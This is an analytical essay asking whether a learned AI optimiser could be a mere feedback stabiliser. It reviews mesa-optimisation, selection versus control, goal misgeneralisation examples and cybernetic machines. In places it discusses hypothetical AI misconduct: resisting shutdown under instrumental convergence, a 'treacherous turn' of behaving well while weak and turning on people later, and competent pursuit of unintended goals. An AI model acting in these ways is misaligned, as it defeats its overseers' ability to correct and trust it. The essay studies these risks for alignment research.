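# Can a learned optimiser be only a stabiliser? Feedback control, goals and superintelligence

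## Feedback loops, learned optimisers and three meanings of "goal"

A feedback controller is a system that measures some quantity, compares the measurement with a reference value and acts to shrink the difference. A household thermostat, for example, holds a room near 20°C through frosts and open doors, and nobody supposes that it plans anything or cares whether it fails. Engineers train modern AI systems rather than writing out their behaviour line by line, and the resulting systems often steer towards outcomes with some skill. Could a trained system get goal-like results purely by correcting errors as they arise, like a very elaborate thermostat? Or does very high performance also require abilities such as predicting consequences and choosing among plans?

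The answer matters because many arguments that advanced AI could end in catastrophe are about systems that pursue goals. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, describes such a system roughly as one that has goals in the external world and beliefs about that world, and does whatever it believes will best achieve those goals. He thinks it far from obvious that a sufficiently capable AI has to be like this, but he expects people to build such agents anyway, because an AI that carries out complicated plans on its own is worth a lot of money. If capability doesn't require goals, there could in principle be a superintelligence (a system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work) to which much of this worry doesn't apply.

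### How a feedback loop works

Pearson's *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, the opening chapter of an engineering textbook, uses a heated house to introduce the parts of a feedback loop. A sensor measures the room's temperature. A controller subtracts that reading from the set point, the value on the dial, and the difference is the error signal. The error drives an actuator, here a furnace, which changes the temperature the sensor measures, closing the loop. Anything else that changes the temperature, such as heat leaking through the walls or an open window, is a disturbance. Ordinary thermostats do this crudely. The furnace runs until the room is slightly too warm, shuts off until it is slightly too cool, then starts again.

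The arithmetic is easier to follow with a heater whose output rises and falls with the error. Suppose a room loses heat at 0.1 per hour times its difference from the outside temperature, while the heater warms it at 0.4 per hour times the error. With a set point of 20°C and 0°C outside, the room's temperature T changes, in degrees per hour, at the rate

0.4 × (20 − T) − 0.1 × (T − 0).

When the room is at 0°C, the heater adds 8 degrees an hour and the room loses none. At 10°C the heater adds 4 and the room loses 1, so it is still warming. At 16°C the heater adds 1.6 and the room loses 1.6, so the temperature stays at (0.4 × 20)/(0.1 + 0.4) = 16°C. A room that began at 18°C would cool to 16°C.

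So the room never reaches 20°C, even though the heater is working properly, because the heater gives out no heat when the error is zero. Åström and Murray (2020), in *Feedback Systems*, give the general rule for controllers that respond in proportion to the error. The fraction of the original error that remains is 1/(1 + kP), where k is the strength of the response and P is how far one steady unit of effort eventually moves the variable. Here k is 0.4 and P is 10, which leaves a fifth of 20°C, or four degrees. Engineers usually fix this with integral action, in which the controller also adds up past errors and uses the running total to drive the heater. The output then keeps rising as long as the room is below 20°C, so the room can settle only at 20°C. Åström and Murray note that even this controller does not predict the future.

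The loop copes well with changes it has no information about. If the outside temperature falls to −10°C, a heater with its output fixed at 1.6 degrees an hour would let the room drop from 16°C to 6°C. The proportional heater would let it drop only to 14°C, even though it has no outdoor thermometer or forecast.

But it has to wait for the error. The Pearson textbook compares simple feedback to driving in thick fog, when the driver can see only the road immediately in front of the car. Anticipating what lies further ahead is a different kind of control. Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow made much the same distinction in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), an early paper in what became cybernetics. They observed that an amoeba merely follows the source it is reacting to, whereas a cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse will be. Here, "stabiliser" will mean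 a controller that, like the amoeba, neither predicts the consequences of its actions nor compares alternatives before acting.

### What training produces

A neural network uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to turn inputs into outputs. Engineers choose an objective, a formula that scores the outputs, and run an algorithm that nudges the parameters many times, each time in a direction that improves the score. Training is therefore a search through possible networks for one that scores well.

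That makes the training algorithm an optimiser as defined in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). An optimiser searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented inside it. The paper calls the training algorithm the base optimiser. The trained network may sometimes run a search of its own, for instance by predicting where several plans would lead and picking the one that scores best. The network is then an optimiser too, and the paper calls it a mesa-optimiser ("mesa" being meant as the opposite of "meta"). Its objective is whatever the base optimiser found that did well in training, and no programmer writes it down.

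Many networks will not be learned optimisers. Hubinger and colleagues point out that selection can happen during training, which leaves behind a set of finely tuned reflexes, or within the network each time it runs. Simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so a network trained on that game does not need to search.

They therefore distinguish what a system is optimised for from what it optimises for. A bottle cap runs no search, but it keeps water in a bottle very reliably because a person searched through possible lids and chose a good one. The example comes from Filan's *Bottle caps aren't optimisers*, which gives Abram Demski much of the credit for it and adds a more awkward case, Filan's own liver. If his liver stopped working, he would die and stop earning, and it is hard to think of anything it could do differently that would make him much richer. Judged only by its behaviour,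 the liver looks like a superb optimiser of his bank balance. That description is plainly wrong, and Filan concluded that a good definition of an optimiser has to refer to what goes on inside the system. In a later review of his post, he wrote that, to the best of his knowledge, nobody had produced such a definition.

Evan Hubinger argued in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP that a network's internals matter, even if its behaviour is what does the damage, because behaviour during training cannot settle what the network will do elsewhere. A network with an internal objective and a network with a bag of heuristics can act identically on every training example, as can two networks with different objectives. He imagines training a network on small mazes that all have a green arrow at the exit, then giving it larger mazes with the arrow somewhere in the middle. One network heads for the exit,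 while another with the same perfect training record navigates expertly to the arrow.

Whether a learned optimiser can be only a stabiliser is an interesting question only if "learned optimiser" means any trained system that itself steers outcomes, by whatever internal method. If it meant "mesa-optimiser", the answer would be no, because mesa-optimisers search and stabilisers don't. Hubinger and colleagues (2019) leave room for the wider reading in a footnote, where they explain that their real worry is a system pushing coherently in an unsafe direction. They assume that search gives a system enough structure to have such a direction, but grant that it is unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient for it. In *Selection vs Control*, Demski (2019) distinguishes systems that sift through candidates from systems that steer as they go. He suggests that a guided missile could track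 its target with a simple model of the world and still have no "goal" in the mesa-optimiser's sense.

### What people mean by "goal"

Demski needed those quotation marks. People use the word "goal" for at least three different things, and a thermostat scores differently on each.

Sometimes they mean the designer's purpose. A thermostat has a goal in this sense because an engineer built it to keep houses comfortable. A clock has one too, although Rosenblueth and colleagues denied that a clock's behaviour is purposeful, since its movement doesn't work towards a final condition. Their example of a machine whose purpose is intrinsic to it was a torpedo that homes on its target. The designer's purpose is a fact about the designer, so a device can have a goal in this sense without steering anything.

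Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares discuss the thermostat in *The Road to Wanting*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The engineer predicted that switching on the heat at the right moment would warm the house, they write, "but the thermostat itself does not know this." They compare it to Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Deep Blue's builders wanted scientific fame and promotions, while the machine searched through chess moves. It would be a mistake to think that Deep Blue wanted its builders to be famous.

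We can test whether a thermostat has any foresight of its own by changing the circumstances it was designed for. Suppose the thermometer sticks at 67°F in a house where the heat comes on below 70°F. An engineer in the room would soon notice that something was wrong, but the thermostat, as the *If Anyone Builds It* supplement describes it, just keeps running the heater. The Pearson textbook gives a household example in which one of its authors had new ovens installed during a renovation, on the other side of the wall from his thermostat. Now he freezes in his study whenever dinner is baking on a cold day. The engineer used a prediction to choose the thermostat's parts, but the device cannot consult that prediction when its assumptions fail.

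An explicit goal is an objective represented inside the system, which the system uses to choose what it does. The simplest kind of thermostat has no such objective. Its two strips of metal, welded together, bend as the temperature changes and trip a switch at a certain curvature. The set point exists only as the position of the switch. A digital thermostat does store the number 20, so its case is less clear. The number helps determine whether the heater runs, but the device only uses it in a subtraction and never compares options. Also, little in the device makes the number represent a temperature. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, points out that the same mechanism, wired to other inputs and outputs, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train.

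Another meaning is behavioural wanting, which ignores mechanism. Soares (2023), in *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, applies the word to any AI that causes a particular outcome from many starting setups and despite many kinds of obstacles. Nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples. But if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, people might start to say it does, whatever they thought was going on inside it.

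By this standard the thermostat does want a warm room, a little. It can warm the room from many starting temperatures and in most weather, but it fails if its sensor sticks. Dennett, who holds that having beliefs and desires is just being reliably predictable on the assumption that one has them, calls the thermostat as "degenerate" a case as could hold anyone's attention. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett denies that it has goals at all. In *Folk-Psychological Explanations* he argues that a single mechanism, a switch that closes at 66 degrees and opens at 70, explains everything the thermostat does. Talk of a goal of 68 adds nothing to that explanation, and he rejects it as false. For Bennett, an animal has a genuine goal when it runs, digs, climbs or keeps still in response to quite different sights and smells, and these acts have in common only that each was a way to get food.

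Bennett's test is useful for AI because it depends on how many different routes to the outcome a system has. But the test concerns explanation, and a system can want things in Soares's behavioural sense without passing it. Yudkowsky and Soares use the term more loosely in *Learning to Want*, another page of their supplement, where they include "anticipating obstacles" in what they mean by an AI that wants things. Anticipation is prediction, so including it in the definition makes the claim that wanting takes more than feedback true by stipulation. Soares's 2023 wording avoids this, so it is the better one to argue with.

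The heated room has a different goal under each meaning. Its designer wanted comfort. The set point is 20°C. An observer who knew neither and only watched the thermometer would conclude that the system was aiming for 16°C, and would revise that to 14°C during the cold snap.

### Possible, sufficient, safe

With the vocabulary in place, the idea that a learned optimiser might be only a stabiliser breaks up into claims that need separate evidence.

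One claim is that training could produce a system that reaches goal-like outcomes through feedback alone. This is hardly in doubt for small cases, since a tiny network can represent the heater's whole rule, which is one subtraction and one multiplication. It is less certain for systems that do impressive things.

A much stronger claim is that feedback alone would be enough for superintelligence. Many people who accept the first claim will reject this one. Yudkowsky and Soares reject it because they think that anything able to do sufficiently hard things will also have wants. If they are right, a pure stabiliser may be easy to build but will never be very capable.

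The last claim is that such a system would be safe, and the main argument for it depends on instrumental convergence. Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom argued that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means, such as resources, self-preservation and protection of their goals from tampering. Even a machine whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to resist being switched off, because it can't fetch the coffee once it is off.

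Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that this conflates the claim that certain means are useful for a wide range of goals with the claim that agents will pursue those means. His main objection is that agents care about several things at once and won't sacrifice all the rest for power. He also notes that arguments from the first claim to the second often assume that AI agents have goals and optimise for them, which may not be obvious. Tarsney, who defends a version of instrumental convergence, explicitly makes an assumption of this kind, that his agents always pick the strategy with the highest expected utility.

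A thermostat is an example of this gap. A backup generator or a lock on the dial would help it keep the room at 20°C, but it will never act to obtain either one, because nothing in it connects generators or locks with the temperature. If a far more capable system worked the same way, this particular argument for expecting it to seek power would fail. But a system can be unsafe without seeking power. The heater with the stuck thermometer, for example, will keep heating the house until the fuel runs out.

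## Conceptual analysis: steering without search

Under the mesa-optimisation paper's definition, a thermostat can never be a mesa-optimiser, however good it gets, because it runs no search. Abram Demski, who works on the theory of agents, thought this definition left out too much. In *Selection vs Control*, his response to the paper on the AI Alignment Forum, he argued that people were using "optimiser" for two quite different kinds of process.

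### Selection and control

A selection process builds a candidate, evaluates it and tries again, often many thousands of times, before it outputs a single choice. Training a neural network works this way. Bad candidates waste only computing time, and evaluating one candidate doesn't change how good the next one is.

A control process gets only one attempt. Demski's main example is a heat-seeking missile, which can't fly one path to see how well it scores and then go back and try another. Each turn it makes changes which turns it can make afterwards.

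Demski tried several ways of making the distinction between selection and control precise, but wasn't satisfied with any of them and ended the essay "still somewhat confused". One idea was that selection gets perfect feedback on each option and control doesn't. But a thermostat with a flawless thermometer is still a controller, and chess programs select moves using only rough estimates of how good each one is. He came closer with the idea that only the final result counts in selection, while every step counts in control. That doesn't fit natural selection, which he regards as selection even though every generation has to survive in the real world.

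The difference between selection and control matters when measuring how strongly something optimises. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed asking how small a target a process hits within a space of possibilities. This measure is fairly objective for selection. If an algorithm scores 1,000 designs and outputs the best, it has hit a target of one in 1,000, and anyone can compare its choice with designs drawn at random. A controller produces only one outcome, so the observer has to supply the alternatives.

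When it is 0°C outside, the proportional heater adds 16 degrees compared with no heater, and none compared with a heater whose output is fixed at the same level. In the cold snap, it adds 8 degrees compared with the fixed heater. Nothing in the heater determines which comparison is right. The observer also has to decide whether to judge it against the 20°C on the dial or the temperature it tends to hold.

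### From the bottle cap to the chess program

At what point does a powerful controller become an agent? Demski works up to the question through a series of examples.

A bottle cap may do its one job very well, but it has no sensors or actuators, so it can't respond to anything. A thermostat adds a feedback loop, which lets it correct deviations. Real thermostats usually have a target temperature somewhere in them, but Demski points out that a thermostat with enough sensors and actuators, connected in a complicated enough way, might have no single place where the target is stored. He thinks of plants as very complex thermostats of this sort, which achieve complicated things in complicated surroundings with no apparent target stored anywhere.

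A guided missile has a simple model of the world, which it uses to track its target. Demski guesses that it computes its course from fixed formulae without comparing alternatives, though he isn't sure that real missiles work this way. A missile that uses its model to predict where the target will be isn't a stabiliser, and if it never searches, it isn't a mesa-optimiser either. So a system that steers without search doesn't necessarily work like a thermostat.

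A chess program adds search. It is still a controller, because it plays the actual game one move at a time and can't take anything back, but before each move it simulates and scores a great many possibilities. Demski calls this the best known way to build a very powerful controller. The search can only be as good as the program's model of the game, while the controller's success depends on the real game. Demski also thinks that things become "agent-like" somewhere earlier in the series, although he doesn't say exactly where.

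Search can produce a controller that doesn't itself search. Engineers may use a physics simulator to try a huge number of slightly different controllers for a robot and keep one that works. The finished robot needn't search for anything. Evolution did something similar with plants. Since training is a search, a trained system can steer without search only in the sense that it doesn't search while running.

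Richard Ngo applied the distinction to intelligent agents in *On Goal-Models* (2026), asking whether they could steer through much more complicated spaces the way a rocket stays on target. He thinks this makes most sense close to the goal. A chief executive can keep a company on a steady upward course by correcting deviations, but a high school student who wants to become a chief executive is so far away that she first has to choose between plans according to how likely each is to work. A commenter objected that this is still control in Demski's sense, because the student gets only one career. The commenter's example of selection was a dancer who learns half a dozen dances, performs them all and keeps the one that the coach likes best. Under either label, the student has to predict what will happen if she follows a plan, which a stabiliser can't do.

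### Networks that learned to learn

One author of the mesa-optimisation paper explained in the comments on *Selection vs Control* that the paper concentrated on search because of an intuition that searching systems stay coherent in strange circumstances. A chess program given a position that nobody has ever seen will still look for moves that score well, whereas a controller seems more likely to just stop working. The author had fairly low confidence in this argument, and added that a distinction based purely on behaviour would be better, but the paper's authors hadn't been able to come up with one.

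Demski replied that a learned controller of the missile type might be both simple and coherent. It might also be harder to detect, because a detector that looked for large amounts of computation used for search would miss it.

He returned to learned controllers in August 2020. He thought they might not be a huge concern, because they don't use a model of the world to strategise the way a searching system does. But a 2018 result from Matthew Botvinick's neuroscience group at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, made him hesitate.

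The group worked with recurrent networks, which have a kind of memory because they carry some internal activity forward from each step to the next. It trained them on series of related tasks by reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm adjusts the network to earn more reward. A typical task was a two-armed bandit, a pair of slot machines with unknown odds that change from one episode to the next. The researchers then froze the network's parameters so that training could no longer change them, and the network still improved within each task. When the odds became volatile, it adjusted its bets faster, as people do, and its rate of adjustment ended up far from that of the algorithm that had trained it. The researchers hadn't set out to build a second learning algorithm, but they concluded that the first had given rise to one, and that this would tend to happen whenever a system with memory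 is trained by reinforcement learning on a sequence of similar tasks.

That behaviour may not have been search. Nevan Wichers pointed out that a crude rule might explain it, such as picking at random 10% of the time and otherwise picking whatever has paid best over the last ten steps. Another commenter replied that researchers in this area usually think the networks do more than that, because their internal activity seems to track the statistics that an ideal gambler would need. But even an ideal gambler's behaviour needn't involve search. Suppose one machine has paid out on 7 of 10 pulls and the other on 2 of 5. If the odds are fixed, the network only has to remember those four numbers and the number of pulls remaining. Working out the best bet from them may take some lookahead, but training can do that in advance, so that the network stores only the answers. With two machines, picking the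 one with the better record takes a single subtraction, which is about as much computation as a thermostat does.

Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, thought the result was almost no evidence about search. An agent that can't see the odds has to base its choices on what has happened so far, so any training that works will produce a network that does this. He compared it to a network that plays the video game Pong and looks at where the ball is. Some people wanted to call all such adaptation search, but he said this would make any generally intelligent system trained this way a mesa-optimiser by definition, and no experiment could make that more or less likely.

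Demski largely accepted this and edited his post to say that the paper was only a small amount of evidence, but he still came away more worried. He thinks there is a fuzzy spectrum between learning a task and learning how to learn, and that systems closer to the second end are less constrained by what they met in training. That worry is reasonable, but it concerns how adaptable a network is, and an adaptable network may or may not search. To find out whether it does, researchers have to look inside the network, as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) did with one that plays the puzzle game Sokoban.

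### Humans, and a lander that follows red ground

Matthew Barnett raised a different objection to the definition of a mesa-optimiser. Humans are usually treated as the prototype, with evolution as the process that optimised them, but Barnett argued that they don't meet the definition. He wrote that the brain usually considers three or four options at most when making a decision. Heuristics have already narrowed the possibilities to those few, and he saw little reason to think that the brain compares them against an explicit objective. Humans are still dangerous, so an AI system could be dangerous without being a mesa-optimiser.

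Wei Dai objected, asking whether the 11 September attackers hadn't searched through possible plans for ones that scored well on their objective. Barnett allowed that terrorist organisations might deliberate a lot in this way, but said he had in mind more typical behaviour, such as walking around, seeking food or working at a job.

But atypical behaviour may be what matters. Another commenter imagined three prisoners. Alice thinks about escape every waking minute, Carol never does, and Bob lives like Carol except for one hour a day in which he works on breaking out. Bob is much more like Carol as a person, but he is much more like Alice as a security problem, because she will only come up with a good plan somewhat sooner. If humans are like Bob, they show that a system can be dangerous without searching all the time, but not that it can be dangerous without searching at all.

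Evan Hubinger took roughly this position. He said, with some uncertainty, that all the models he was most worried about search internally, at least to the extent that humans do. On AXRP he explained that he cares about search because when a system picks from a large space of options by some criterion, a great deal of selection goes into satisfying that criterion, so it had better be one that people want satisfied.

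Shah agreed with Barnett, though he noted that Barnett had written his post right after a conversation with him. Shah thought it very unlikely that most powerful AI systems would be optimisers in the paper's sense. He thought the argument for risk requires only a system whose capabilities carry over to new situations while its objective doesn't, where the "objective" is whatever best explains the system's behaviour. He also thought the definition affects which remedies people try. Someone who accepts the strict version might develop tools to find and check the objective inside a network, and those tools could fail on a dangerous network that has no such objective. Vlad Mikulik, one of the paper's authors, was sympathetic to the criticism. He later recommended his own summary of the work partly because it "deemphasises the mechanism of optimisation" (*All of Vlad Mikulik's Comments + Replies*).

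Dai had also asked for a realistic example of a system that fails dangerously without being a mesa-optimiser. Barnett answered with a thought experiment about a simulated lunar lander. The true marker of a landing pad is a pair of flags, one on each side, but every pad in training is also red, and the lander learns to go by the colour. If the red ground is to the left, it fires the left thruster at 45% and the right one at 50%. If the red ground is to the right, it swaps those numbers. If the red ground is directly below, it fires both at 35%. If the lander is then used somewhere with blue landing pads and a red crater, it will guide itself competently into the crater.

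This lander is a stabiliser. Its error signal is the direction of the red ground, and each rule makes the error smaller. It doesn't predict or compare anything, and it has no objective inside it. Barnett warned that calling the lander mistaken about where the landing pad is would only be our way of describing it. The lander locates the red ground accurately, so better information won't make it correct itself.

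Barnett admitted that a lander setting down gently in the wrong place isn't much of a catastrophe. So he imagined a far more capable system with the same outer structure, which identifies the type of situation it is in and calls a matching subroutine, such as "prove this theorem" or "compute the fastest route to Paris". A commenter asked whether computing the route involves search. Barnett replied that it does, but that the failure comes from the outer loop rather than the search, because the outer loop can misidentify the situation and call the wrong subroutine.

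Hubinger thought this was just optimisation with a switch that sets the objective, which fits the mesa-optimisation framework quite neatly. Barnett found that description forced. Suppose someone tells a person to become a doctor if a coin lands heads and a lawyer if it lands tails. We could invent a strange quantity that this person is maximising, just as we could say that a calculator maximises the probability of displaying whatever its code makes it display. But that quantity would explain less than the instructions do.

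Barnett has a point about objectives, but the larger example doesn't support the claim about search, because its competence at hard tasks comes from subroutines that search. At most, it shows that a very capable system could lack a single overall objective. Hubinger's more basic reply was that a system needs optimisation to get capabilities robust enough to pose a serious risk. He was unsure about that too, and neither lander tests it, because the simple one does nothing difficult and the capable one searches.

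### Optimisation as a pattern of behaviour

In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint defines an optimising system without singling out an optimiser. Such a system tends to move from a wide range of starting configurations (its basin of attraction) towards a much smaller set of target configurations, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it. The system includes everything involved, such as a room together with its heater, or builders together with their bricks.

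One of Flint's examples is a short program that finds the square root of 2. It starts with a guess x, measures the error as (x² − 2)², and repeatedly shifts the guess by a thousandth of the error's slope in the direction that reduces the error. From a guess of 1, the first step leads to 1.004. If someone changes the guess to 5 while the program runs, it returns to √2. This doesn't work for every number, though Flint writes as though it does. From −1 the program settles on −√2, and from 30 its guesses diverge to infinity. He does stress that every basin of attraction has limits.

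A ball in a valley qualifies as an optimising system, and so does a tree, which can grow back even after someone cuts it down at the base. Billiard balls don't qualify, because nudging one changes where they all come to rest. A bottle cap doesn't qualify either, because it keeps water in the bottle but can't bring back a drop that has got out. The definition also settles Daniel Filan's puzzle about whether his liver is optimising his bank balance. A person trying to make money, together with the economy, is an optimising system, and Flint thinks it is a mistake to ask which organ does the optimising.

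Flint grades optimising systems by how many kinds of disturbance they survive, how cleanly they divide into a part that acts and a part that it acts on, and how easily a tiny change gives them a different target. The heated room does rather well on the last criterion. If someone turns the dial from 20 to 25 on a freezing day, the room will settle at (0.4 × 25)/(0.1 + 0.4) = 20°C instead of 16°C. A ball in a valley is harder to redirect. But the room survives few kinds of disturbance. In Flint's example, gravity can't get the ball over a barrier placed in its way, but an intelligent robot tasked with getting it to the bottom could. On his account, the ball and the robot differ in degree.

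That makes the definition very inclusive. *Defining optimization*, an undated essay, raises the objection that most definitions of this kind count any system that settles down, however simple, whereas people are interested in optimisation because it is unusual or impressive. On Flint's definition, the heated room counts as an optimiser and a marble in a bowl would too, so "a stabiliser can optimise" is almost trivially true.

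In a comment on *Selection vs Control*, Adam Shimi suggested reconciling the two views by treating internal search as a special case of optimisation in Flint's sense. Everything that searches would then be an optimising system, but some optimising systems wouldn't search. Another commenter objected that a search takes place within a model of the world, so a system with a wrong model may search without optimising anything outside itself. Shimi answered that the search still pushes the computer's own memory towards a small set of states, so the computer counts as an optimising system even if its surroundings don't.

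The commenter then pointed to programs that optimise without gradually approaching a solution. To minimise (x − 3)², a program can work out the slope, 2(x − 3), set it to zero and solve for x = 3. It makes no intermediate guess that anyone could disturb. Both of them accepted half of Shimi's picture, that a system can steer reliably towards an outcome without searching. They disagreed about whether search guarantees that anything outside the system gets steered, and the exchange didn't settle this.

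### Goal misgeneralisation without an explicit goal

Barnett's lander is an example of what researchers now call goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes this as happening when an agent "retains its capabilities out-of-distribution yet pursues the wrong goal". Out-of-distribution means in conditions unlike those of its training. Shah was later the first author of *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which has a stricter definition that applies beyond reinforcement learning. In the new conditions, the model must have the capabilities needed for the intended goal, but its behaviour must fit some other goal and not the intended one.

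Neither definition requires the model to represent a goal. The lander can fly to any patch of ground whose colour it responds to, and it would need only a small adjustment to follow blue. Its behaviour fits "land on red" but not "land on the pad". A heater with a stuck thermometer no longer controls any temperature, so it isn't a case of goal misgeneralisation. The thermostat with new ovens behind its wall comes closer, because it still regulates its own patch of wall very well while the study gets cold.

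Trained networks do behave like this. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes an agent that learned to collect keys and open boxes with them. In new conditions it kept competently collecting keys long after it had more than it could use. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) includes a check that low scores in its experiments weren't just due to incompetence. The networks did well on levels where the true goal and a stand-in for it called for the same behaviour. On levels where the two goals called for different behaviour, the networks that scored badly on the true goal scored well on the stand-in, even though training had never rewarded it separately.

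These experiments show the behaviour but not the mechanism behind it. Barnett had discussed a similar game with keys and chests, and thought a small network could play it using two rules: follow the wall until a key comes into view, then go to the key. Planning might produce the same behaviour. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* points out that if a system does plan, a better model of the world can make matters worse, because the system then plans more competently towards the wrong goal.

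Looking inside a system may not settle what its goal is either. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) gives the example of a mouse that learns to find cheese but is only aware of looking for something yellow. Where the only yellow thing is cheese, the mouse is in effect seeking cheese, but an investigator would find nothing in its head to show this. A goal depends partly on the surroundings. Similarly, the goal "land on the pad" was never in the lander, and it described the lander's behaviour only while the pads were red.

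The lander's three rules show that a system can steer competently towards something nobody intended without search or an internal representation of a goal. They are not evidence that such a system could do anything very hard, or that training would produce one when the task is hard.

If training did produce one, Demski suggests in *Selection vs Control*, it might be severely misaligned, but not through an explicitly planned "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and turns on people once it is strong enough to succeed. He added that nobody understood learned optimisers well enough to say such things with confidence, but his reasoning seems sound. To decide to wait, a system has to predict that acting now would fail and acting later would work, and then compare the two. The lander can't do that, so if there had been a red crater on its first day of training, it would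 have flown into it and its engineers would have seen it happen.

This protection only covers plans that the network would have to make itself. In a later discussion of very small circuits, Demski noted that a circuit that does not search could still behave the same way as an agent that does, "which is exactly as concerning". A network could therefore carry out a betrayal it had never planned, if training had somehow selected for the right sequence of responses.

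## Machines and animals: how far simple loops reach

Like Barnett's lander, the toy vehicles in the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg's book *Vehicles* (1984) were thought experiments. Braitenberg started with machines simple enough to understand completely, then asked how they would look to someone who couldn't see the wiring.

### Two sensors and two motors

One of his vehicles has a light sensor on each side of its front and a wheel on each side of its back. A wire connects each sensor to the motor of one wheel, and the brighter the light on the sensor, the faster that wheel turns.

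Suppose a lamp stands ahead of the vehicle and slightly to the left, so that the left sensor reads 6 and the right one reads 4. If each sensor drives the wheel on its own side, the left wheel turns faster and the vehicle swings right, away from the lamp, then slows down as the light gets dimmer. An onlooker would say it was afraid, and Braitenberg described it as a coward. If the wires cross, the right wheel turns faster, so the vehicle swings towards the lamp and speeds up until it hits the lamp. Braitenberg described this vehicle as aggressive. He also considered wires that slow a wheel down when the light gets brighter. With those wires uncrossed, the vehicle turns to the lamp and comes to rest facing it, which he called love.

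The aggressive vehicle is a feedback controller. Its error signal is the difference between the two sensor readings, and turning towards the lamp reduces that difference to zero. No component calculates the difference, which takes effect only because one wheel turns faster than the other. The set point of zero isn't stored anywhere either. It results from the two sides being alike, so if the left motor were slightly weak, the vehicle would tend to keep the lamp a little to its right.

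These vehicles are easy to defeat. If the coward starts out pointing exactly at the lamp, both sensors read the same, so it accelerates straight into the lamp instead of turning away. If a pane of glass stood in front of the lamp, the aggressive vehicle would push against it until its battery ran out. The aggressive vehicle can reach the lamp from many starting positions but gets past almost no obstacles, so it has very little behavioural wanting.

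Braitenberg thought it was much easier to invent such a machine than to work out its wiring by watching it, and that people who only watch will usually overestimate its complexity. That is a good reason to distrust words like "fear" and "aggression" here, but it doesn't show that all impressive behaviour has a simple cause.

### Does a governor represent anything?

In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder argued that a controller need not contain anything that stands for what it controls. His example was the governor that James Watt used to keep steam engines running at a constant speed.

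Bechtel explains how the device works in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*. The engine's flywheel turns a vertical spindle, which carries two hinged arms with metal balls on their ends. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and upwards, and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. When the engine slows, the arms drop and the valve opens.

A programmer given the same job might write a list of steps: measure the speed, compare it with the desired speed, calculate the change in steam pressure, adjust the valve and repeat. Van Gelder pointed out that the governor has no such steps, and he argued that it has no representations either. People usually explain how it works without mentioning representations. The angle of the arms also doesn't track the engine's speed very well, since it lags behind whenever the speed is changing. His main argument was that arm angle and engine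 speed continuously determine each other, a relationship he thought was too subtle to describe as one thing standing for another. He hoped minds might turn out to work in a similar way.

Bechtel replied that the valve can't respond directly to the flywheel's speed. Watt added the arms to put the speed into a form the valve could use, and we can't understand the governor without knowing this. On Bechtel's account, something represents the speed if its job is to carry information about the speed to a part that acts on that information, even if the information is late or wrong.

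This account makes sense of one way a governor can fail. If the belt that turns the spindle snaps, the arms drop as they would if the engine had stopped. The valve then opens wide and the engine races. It is natural to call the arms' low position a false reading, like the stuck thermometer's.

But even if Bechtel is right, the governor's arms carry information only about the current speed. Nothing in the governor carries information about what the speed would be if the valve opened further, so it would have a representation but no world model. Bechtel calls such representations very low-level, and mentions the argument that long-range planning needs representations of things that aren't present.

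### A machine that rewires itself

Unlike the vehicles and the governor, the homeostat could change its own wiring. W. Ross Ashby, a psychiatrist at Barnwood House, a mental hospital outside Gloucester in England, built it in 1948. Time's *The Thinking Machine* compared it to four storage batteries set in a square, and reported that Ashby thought it the closest thing to a synthetic human brain that anyone had yet designed.

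Ashby built the four units from Royal Air Force bomb-control equipment. Each had a pivoted magnet on top and sent out a current that depended on the magnet's angle. The currents pushed on all the magnets, so moving one disturbed the others, which then disturbed the first. Depending on the wiring, the disturbance either died away and the magnets returned to the centre, or grew until the magnets swung to the ends of their range.

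Each unit also had a switch with 25 positions, each of which gave the unit's connections a different strength or direction that Ashby had set at random. The switch stayed where it was as long as the unit's magnet stayed within certain limits. If the magnet went outside them, the switch moved to another position every few seconds until the magnet came back and stayed within them. Ashby called this ultrastability.

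The four switches allow 25⁴ = 390,625 wirings, and the machine has no information about which ones work. When Ashby reversed a connection by hand, the magnets swung, the switches clicked round and the machine usually settled again. The change that restored balance could be in a different connection from the one he had reversed. Ashby compared this to monkeys that regained control of their eyes after a surgeon had swapped the eye muscles.

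To an onlooker, the homeostat seems to want stability and to be willing to try almost anything to get it. Judged by behaviour, it is a better example of wanting than a thermostat, because it can recover from interference with its own wiring. It tries each wiring by running it, with real consequences, and keeps the first one that works. This may look like search, but the homeostat doesn't evaluate wirings beforehand or compare them with each other, so it is still a stabiliser, though an unusually flexible one.

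Blind rewiring gets much harder as a machine grows. Suppose each unit has an even chance of finding a suitable setting on each try, and all the units have to be right at the same time. Four units would need 16 tries on average. A hundred units would need 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, which at one try per second would take vastly longer than the age of the universe. Ashby recognised this problem and argued that a large system has to adapt part by part, with each part keeping its own successes while the others keep trying. A hundred units would then need only about eight rounds. This works only for problems that can be divided into nearly independent parts.

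### Bacteria that swim towards food

The gut bacterium *E. coli* can't steer, but it can still move towards food. It swims in a roughly straight line for about a second, tumbles for about a tenth of a second, and sets off again in a more or less random direction. If the concentration of food has been rising, the cell delays its next tumble. Suppose its runs towards the food average 1.5 seconds and its runs away from it average 1 second. At 20 micrometres a second, one average run of each kind leaves the cell 10 micrometres closer to the food.

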